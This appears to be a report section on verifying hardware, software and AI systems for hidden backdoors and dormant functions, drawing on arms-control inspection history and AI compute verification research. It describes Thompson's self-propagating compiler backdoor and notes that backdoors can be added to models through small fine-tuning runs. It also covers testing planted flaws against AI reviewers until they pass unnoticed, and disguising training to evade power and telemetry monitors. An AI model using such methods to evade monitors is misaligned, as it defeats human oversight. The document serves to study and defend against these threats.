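The 37 out of 40 result also comes from changes made at random places, whereas a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same photographs to find out whether the misses came from poor images or from cells that look alike. Their method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell, caught all the planted changes.

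They then used it to compare every pair of cells that have the same width but different functions. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre set were indistinguishable, as was one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre sets. Many of the most similar pairs have opposite functions, such as one cell that passes a signal on and another that reverses it. When Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in the design of a small processor, the processor no longer kept ordinary programs out of protected memory.

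That change was always active, so a test program that tried to open protected memory would have exposed it. Dorschel and colleagues expect that a version with a trigger would need significantly more replaced cells. The trigger would hide the function from ordinary tests but add changes that a microscope could detect, unless those changes all used lookalike cells too. Better images might distinguish some of the lookalike pairs. It would be cheaper to design the chip without lookalike cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would make it only slightly larger or slower.

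A match between a chip and its design file shows that the factory built what the designer asked for. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that the designer put in, because it would appear in both the file and the chip. The method therefore suits a company that trusts its own designers but not its factory. A buyer who distrusts the designer needs someone to review the design itself, which is possible only if the designer shares it.

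### Huawei's source code

Britain did persuade a supplier, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, to share its software designs. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the government. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write. Huawei owned the centre, but the government vetted the staff, and auditors checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. A board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work.

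In 2018 the Huawei evaluation centre in Britain had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. Yet the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, the same conclusion the board had reached the year before.

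One obstacle was that telecoms equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The centre had to show that the source code it had read produced the binaries in British networks. Otherwise, its staff might have spent eight years reading code that differed from what the equipment was running.

The obvious check is to compile the source code again and compare the result with the installed product. Huawei provided four products for a trial of this check. The centre completed it for one, a piece of broadband equipment, but British companies couldn't use that version because it depended on other software they didn't have. Work on the other three was unfinished at the end of 2018.

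The cause was the way Huawei built its software. The machines used to compile it contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source on different runs. Components with identical version numbers sometimes differed significantly. The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep trying to match individual products.

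The code was in poor condition too. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

The NCSC did not believe that these defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement covers only the defects that had been found, so it can't rule out a backdoor that nobody found. An accidental flaw can also be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that someone who knew of the flaws and could access the equipment might be able to stop parts of a network from working, although British companies had arranged their networks in a way that made this harder.

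Matching improved in 2020, ten years after the centre opened. Huawei supplied eight product builds that year whose source code the centre could link to the installed software, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. Huawei also promised to do the same for every official release sold to British carriers from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality that year. The government later ended the board's work, as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported in June 2024.

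Few buyers will get as much access to a foreign supplier's software as Britain did. The centre was good at finding flaws and telling phone companies about them. But it could not certify that the equipment was safe, and no amount of reading software in that state would have justified doing so.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Even if the source and the binary had matched perfectly, the inspectors would still have been relying on the compiler. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained the danger in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

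Thompson imagined altering a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program. When it compiles that program, it adds a backdoor that accepts a secret password. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the code that inserts the backdoor.

So Thompson added another rule. Programmers often use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next one. When the altered compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new binary. The saboteur can then delete the rules from the source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered binary gets another altered binary, and the backdoor survives in every new version that the compiler still recognises. An inspector could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

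Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from software they have no other reason to trust. The same worry applies to the other programs that handle a binary and to the hardware they run on.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a practical reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, needs the suspect compiler's binary (A), its source code (S) and a second compiler (T) from an independent supplier.

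1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will not look like A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A is a faithful translation of S, A and B should do the same job and produce the same output when they compile S. A's output is A itself, as step 1 confirmed, and B's output is C, so A and C should be identical. If A contains Thompson's rules, nothing should make T put them into B, so C will lack them and A and C will differ.

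The method works only if T doesn't contain a matching trick. T may have other faults, even a backdoor of its own, as long as it translates S correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and a cautious inspector can repeat the test with a third compiler. The compilation must give the same result every time, or harmless differences will look like sabotage. The computer that does the comparison must also be trustworthy.

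Wheeler's thesis applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with a compiler from Intel as T. The method also flagged a small compiler that contained a deliberate trap. A successful test shows that the binary corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to check it for traps.

### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds extend this kind of comparison to ordinary software. Developers remove incidental details that vary between builds, such as the time of compilation or the order in which a computer lists its files, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several people can then build the program separately and compare results. If a saboteur has tampered with the official build machine, the file it produces will differ from everyone else's.

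Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can already do this for most of its software. The comparison helps only if independent people carry it out. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file, and Wheeler's method is useful in that case. They also need source code that hasn't been tampered with, since anyone who rebuilt xz Utils from the backdoored release package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

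For equipment already in service, the inspector also needs a reliable copy of the software on the device. A version number on a screen is poor evidence, since the software being checked may be producing it. The Huawei centre's trials began with binaries the company supplied, so the centre would have needed a further check to show that a particular base station was running the same files.

### AI code review

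By 2026, AI models were finding large numbers of software flaws, which makes up for much of the shortage of skilled code readers that limited the Huawei centre. They can also read parts of a program that tests seldom reach. For example, a rule that disables a train at a particular workshop is almost impossible to activate by chance, but a reader can notice a list of coordinates in the train's software and ask why it is there.

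A saboteur can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary programming mistake. In November 2003, somebody broke into a server holding a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines. They looked like a routine check that included the condition "if the user is the administrator". But they had one equals sign where the check needed two, which in the C programming language made the user the administrator instead of checking whether they were. Programmers often make this mistake by accident. The Linux developers noticed the change because it had no matching record in their main archive, so they didn't need to spot the flaw in the code to catch it.

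The Huawei centre also found code whose purpose was ambiguous. Huawei required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions for copying data, but definitions in the base station's source code quietly turned calls to a safe version into calls to an unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Their most likely motive was to pass an internal check with less work, but a saboteur could have written the same code.

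An operator who only wants a safe product can fix the flaw without knowing why it is there. The motive matters more when the operator is deciding whether to keep buying from the supplier, but an AI reviewer can't determine the motive from the code alone.

It may also be hard to tell from a long list of flaws how many remain. Suppose that one reviewer finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 80 imply a total of about 200, of which 60 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two AI models trained on similar code may well miss the same flaws, in which case the true total is higher. A saboteur can also test a planted flaw on the same models before delivering the code, and rewrite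 the flaw until the models miss it.

Even a perfect review applies to only one version of the product. The NCSC wanted the Huawei centre to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, and a supplier can release many updates in that time. AI could help by reading the changes in each update before anyone installs it, which is much less work than reading the whole program. Ruter's plan to hold updates before they reach its buses would leave time for such a check. But many updates repair security flaws, and attackers can study an update to learn what it repairs, so delaying it for checking leaves the old flaw open for longer.

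## What did arms inspectors learn about weapons capacity hidden in civilian industry?

Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain, so it had a reason to let inspectors read its code. Arms inspectors often work in countries that would rather keep them out. They have long experience with *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can produce vaccines or anthrax, and a rocket can launch a satellite or a nuclear warhead. A factory can therefore make civilian products for years while its owner keeps it ready to make weapons.

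### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

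The two political scientists classified 24 weapons technologies, some more than once to cover different periods, and compared the results with the history of arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements met few obstacles | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

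Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could now distinguish the two, and the countries agreed on missile limits in 1972 without inspections.

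*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe answer that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that the rockets had changed since then. Better satellites and different rockets probably both helped, but the first suggests building a better detector, while the second suggests making the product easier to recognise.

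Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge whether a technology is easy to recognise: its physical properties, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it to military use. A dormant function is hard to recognise by any of them. The pagers in Lebanon looked and worked like ordinary pagers, people carried them in the same way, and turning one into a weapon took only as long as sending a message. How integrated a dormant function is depends on the product that contains it. A pager has few uses, whereas the same AI model may handle a bank's customer letters and its source code, so a full examination of how the bank uses the model would reveal far more than an examination of a pager.

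### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and the rivals could share the savings. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by opening every factory and base to inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn how to attack those sites.

Their model can be put in simplified form. State B promises not to arm, and state A monitors it. In each period B can secretly spend an amount k on arming, with a probability λ of success. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Cheating that comes to light costs B the benefits of the deal, worth S. Success is worth G more to B than the punishment would leave it with. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B will keep its promise if

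[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1. If B has a 20% chance of success per period, A must detect at least 12.5% of failed attempts. If B's chance is 50%, A must detect 80%, so A needs to monitor much more closely when B can arm quickly.

More openness raises τ, but it also lets A learn more about B's defences. Beyond some point, A gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that satisfies A is still safe for B.

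Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody learns at once when B has succeeded, which is why λ appears on the left side. That assumption doesn't hold for dormant capabilities, because a state that hides a weapon in a rival's trucks or networks has succeeded without anyone else knowing. If A learns of a success only by detecting it, with the same probability τ, the left side shrinks to τS. The required detection rates in the example then rise from 12.5% to 30% and from 80% to 90%. Coe and Vaynman also assume that A's monitoring never raises false alarms, but all port scanners raise some.

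The trade-off is different when the hidden function is inside an exported product. The buyer can take the product apart without anyone's permission, and the secrets at risk are the seller's designs and source code. Footholds in a network are harder to handle by agreement. To confirm that a foreign government had none, inspectors would have to search its intelligence services' records, which no government is likely to allow. The network's owner can search only its own machines.

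### A missile plant with foreign inspectors at the gate

Inspectors have sometimes managed to tell apart two products that look alike. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, and wanted to keep making the SS-25 there, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

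The stages inside were different. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. Inspectors could rely on this 20-centimetre difference because the plant could not remove it without redesigning the missile. The new design would probably have needed flight tests, which American sensors could have observed.

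The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gates, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it with an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could have a canister opened eight times a year to look inside. Soviet inspectors had comparable rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where they measured large vehicles as they left.

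The first Americans arrived on 2 July 1988, but CargoScan was not ready. In early 1990 Soviet officials were still objecting to its safety procedures and the way it stored data. On 9 March they removed an unscanned missile that had waited in the American compound for more than a week, and two more unscanned missiles left the same day. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Secretary of State protested and both governments sent experts to the plant. By the end of the month the inspectors were imaging the railcars.

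For the first 21 months, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight canister openings a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year. Eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, and about a 67% chance of finding at least one if there were ten. A few extra missiles would have made little military difference, so a check likely to catch a large violation was useful even before the X-rays worked.

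In the first round of talks, the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Coe and Vaynman recount how American officials realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. Under the narrower arrangement that followed, a sensor at one plant's gate could show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to think that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

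*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another instrument, a detector that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 by the neutrons coming from their warheads. An SS-20 usually carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. The detector was useful at missile bases, whereas the missiles X-rayed at Votkinsk had no warheads yet.

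The gate monitoring did not cover other factories, and the treaty allowed it only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes evidence that included the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved, which suggests it came from intelligence work. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

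### Aircraft with visible differences

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited heavy bombers, but the United States and the Soviet Union also used bomber airframes for other jobs, such as carrying fuel. Under the treaty's text (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979), an aircraft of a bomber type would be exempt from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these differences by national technical means, which in practice meant mainly satellites.

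The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft in service as tankers and promised to give them visible differences from bombers within six months of the treaty taking effect. For example, a bomber needs doors to drop its weapons through, so a tanker without them could not bomb anything, and a photograph could show that they were missing. The missing doors were therefore more reliable evidence than a painted label.

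The treaty accepted a weaker sign for existing heavy bombers. Those that carried long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that didn't, but the difference could be purely external. The United States gave its missile-carrying B-52G bombers rounded fairings where the wings met the body. The missiles didn't require that shape, so an observer had to trust that bombers without fairings carried no missiles.

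Where inspectors could not see a difference between missiles, the negotiators made a rule about what to assume. If either country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if it carried only one, so nobody had to look inside. A buyer could treat update channels the same way and assume that a manufacturer can control any bus whose channel reaches the power system, as Ruter in effect did. The drawback is that the buyer then treats honest manufacturers and saboteurs alike.

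SALT II never entered into force, although both governments said they would respect its limits. The treaty is better evidence that rivals could design a workable rule than that the rule would have caught a government determined to cheat.

### Wartime capacity inside Soviet biotechnology

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially ran civilian biotechnology. Its institutes and factories made vaccines and other medical products, but they also developed biological weapons. Some factories kept equipment ready to produce germs in bulk if Moscow ordered mobilisation.

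Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed that Biopreparat's civilian status was a cover and that the weapons programme was much larger than Western governments had thought. The United States and Britain pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for access, and in January 1991 their specialists visited four Biopreparat sites.

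At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors argued with their hosts over access to a chamber for testing germs spread by explosions. The hosts also kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, a staff member said the laboratory was working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted him. In Pasechnik's old institute, the visitors saw a milling machine that could have ground dried germs into a fine powder, but their hosts said it was for salt. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that the hosts did not credibly explain many of the activities.

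Vaccine researchers also test aerosols, and drug companies grind powders, so much of the equipment could have had an innocent use. The combination was deeply suspicious, and the visitors left convinced that the programme was continuing, but they found no weapon. They knew what to look for only because Pasechnik had told their governments.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped prepare the sites for the visit. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described what no visitor could have seen, including the mobilisation plans. According to Alibek, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in about ten months once ordered to start. Kazakhstan let American officials into the plant in 1995, and they found 20,000-litre fermenters. Their size supports his claim about large capacity but doesn't show what the plant's owners planned to grow. Other experts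 have disputed some of Alibek's other claims about what Soviet scientists achieved.

Alibek had also been on a return visit to American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme there, but that his superiors in Moscow wanted a report that there was one. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but buildings once used for it were still standing, and an inspector who expected to find weapons could treat those buildings as evidence.

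### Iraq's animal-feed factory

Iraq built Al Hakam in the desert southwest of Baghdad in the late 1980s to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq told the inspectors that Al Hakam produced protein for animal feed. The plant was remote, heavily guarded and spread over a wide area, which was odd for a feed factory but did not prove that it had made weapons. It later also made a biological pesticide, so Iraq had real civilian production to show inspectors.

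Purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, undermined the story. UNSCOM used information from supplier countries to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the supply would have lasted nearly two centuries, but growth medium keeps for only a few years. It had also arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, while hospitals buy small packs because the medium spoils soon after a container is opened.

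UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes of growth medium. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing medium to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

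Iraq made its first admission about its biological programme more than five weeks before Kamel fled, because inspectors had compared what the country bought with what its cover story could explain. Coe and Vaynman write that outsiders discovered most of the programme only after his defection. That is fair for the weapons, but it understates the role of the import records.

The comparison worked because Iraq had run the plant, and making thousands of litres of anthrax takes tonnes of growth medium. A standby factory like those in the Soviet mobilisation plan can go for years without buying any, and an inspector who checks its purchases will find only what the civilian work needs. An inspector who can get inside may still identify it by its oversized equipment, as at Stepnogorsk.

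After Al Hakam, it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was hiding more, and American officials took its obstruction of later inspections as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself. Inspectors had the most trouble at the palaces he lived in and the offices of a security service that had hidden weapons work but also guarded him. He had reason to be afraid, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had reportedly used inspection visits to contact them. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the Americans did not find the weapons they suspected after invading in 2003. A supplier that refuses to show its source code may likewise be protecting something harmless, so the refusal is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

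### Searching for undeclared nuclear sites

Before the Gulf War, inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the secret weapons programme was using buildings next to the declared ones. The programme came to light only after an American-led coalition had defeated Iraq. The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, and they missed that the declarations were incomplete.

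The agency's standard agreement, from the early 1970s, concentrated on declared sites. According to experts cited by Baker, this was because the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few countries could build them, and believed no government would accept inspectors who could search anywhere. Inspections under the same agreement later failed to reveal secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

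After 1991 the IAEA began to use existing powers it had neglected, such as asking for the designs of new facilities earlier and taking environmental samples. In 1997 it adopted the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state has to accept separately. A state with a protocol has to declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice.

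A search for an undeclared site usually starts with satellite images, trade records or a tip from a government's intelligence service. If inspectors get in, they wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory. Uranium processing leaves particles that are very hard to remove completely, so a sample can reveal work that ended years ago. In Iran, samples from three undeclared places contained processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. The IAEA knew there had been activity at these places but could not establish exactly what it was.

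Baker found no known case of a state building a secret plant for nuclear fuel while under an Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging but short, and Iran is the only state known to have seriously tested the protocol. Evaluation is also slow. The IAEA reported in its statement for 2021 that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

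### Could AI verification work in the same way?

Baker thinks it could, with a good deal of preparation, for one kind of AI activity, the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log that shows any tampering, would help inspectors check whether a training run had followed the rules. Inspectors would also visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there and nobody had altered them.

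The argument is that data centre inspections would raise worries about revealing locations and letting inspectors close to secrets, both of which governments have already accepted in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

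Baker sets two conditions. Engineers must first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments must also set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly once there is political will. Nuclear inspections expanded this way, from research reactors to all declared nuclear sites and then to undeclared ones, although the last step came only after a near-disaster in Iraq. Baker calls these conditions "tall orders" and expresses only qualified optimism.

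Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which trained experts from either side can repeat and judge by an objective standard. They see no equivalent for AI systems that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers have begun to examine models' inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

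Vaynman and Volpe are even more pessimistic. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because it will look like civilian AI and both armies and companies will use it everywhere. Their data support this forecast only indirectly, since they studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage. Under such rules, a government could not respond to a dormant function until somebody activated it.

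Baker and the sceptics are mostly discussing different things. Baker's proposal concerns chips, which inspectors can count, open and compare with a list. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. How well inspectors can find undeclared chips is a separate problem. Fujimoto and Benz's objection concerns what a model will do, which inspectors cannot determine by counting chips.

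It is also slightly too strong, because inspectors can make some exact measurements on AI models. They can compare a model's file with an approved copy bit by bit, and two rival governments would get the same answer. But as with a chip and its design file, a match can't rule out a backdoor that is in both.

The successful inspections depended on features that the weapon needed or could not easily lose, such as the length of a missile stage, a bomber's doors or uranium dust. A dormant function in an AI model has no fixed feature of that kind. A model with a backdoor can have the same number of weights as a clean one and use the same chips and the same amount of electricity. Only the values of some weights differ, and another saboteur's backdoor would change them differently.

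Baker's chip records also might not show that somebody had planted a backdoor. The proposal covers training that uses enormous amounts of computing power. A saboteur can add a backdoor to a finished model with a short round of extra training, which may need too little computing power for any limit on large training runs to apply.

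## What can monitoring of computing power see?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so a government that knows where those chips are and what they are used for can learn a good deal about who is training large models. The other ingredients are harder to track. Code and data take up almost no space, and electricity has so many uses that accounting for all of it would mean inspecting most of the economy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its plan for checking AI treaties on chips.

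The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to find secret data centres. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. But they would miss any chips that smugglers had already diverted.

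### What a training threshold counts

Rules on AI training usually apply above a threshold, expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. The standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also has to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

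*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds that governments have adopted and the strictest one proposed. The strictest comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation where Rahman works.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the government |
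| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for fine-tuning | Ban |

A threshold based on training operations is a rough guide to which models might be dangerous, and it is becoming less reliable because it misses gains in capability that don't come from training a bigger model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several sources of such gains. Users can let a model compute for longer before answering, connect it to tools, or combine it with data that its developer never had. In one case the paper cites, a new technique for using extra computing let a model with only 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models.

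### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking four claims. Inspectors check correctness by verifying that the owner used the declared chips as stated and that the resulting models follow the rules. They check completeness by verifying that known data centres did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat needs to get past only one check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat will build the hidden data centre.

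Baker and colleagues then propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own activity | Needs unusually secure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
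| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors estimate total activity and rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

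The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. They also have the best record, since it took a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The technical layers are mostly still plans, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until engineers have built working versions and tested them against attacks.

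The scheme is meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Checking smaller ones would require more precise methods and might intrude on ordinary people's computers.

### A rhythm in the power supply

A data centre that has declared its chips may still use them for undeclared training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal this. During training, many chips usually calculate together and then exchange results before the next step. They draw about 30% less power during the exchange, so the site's consumption rises and falls roughly once a second. Power draw has no such steady rhythm when chips are answering users' requests.

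The rhythm drifts because each step waits for the slowest chip. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% when the frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. This method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift they tried, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording.

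The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32% because the high and low phases largely cancelled out.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. To watch a site for longer, Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole run.

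They also simulated eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all, and the detector caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. The best disguise they found hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have caught most of the rest, because the evidence against them did not build up over time.

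An operator using that disguise would need 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Another disguise, which was easier to detect, required 267% more. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different. They also cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp on a real Nvidia H200 chip, in which four other disguises reduced the amount of work done by 28% to 69%.

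Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power recordings. They drew on published measurements for the training part, but made their own model of a data centre serving users and haven't compared it with a real one. Some ordinary jobs and equipment also draw power in a regular rhythm, so a real site might produce more false alarms.

The simulated honest data centre had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that adjusts an existing model. The detector has to ignore these small jobs to be useful, so it would also miss a backdoor added through one of them.

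### Readings from the chips themselves

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a test on real hardware. Nvidia chips report their own temperature, power draw, memory use and similar figures. The researchers recorded nine of these figures once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included training, ordinary AI use and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. A program learned to distinguish training from everything else without access to the model's weights or data. It classified 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

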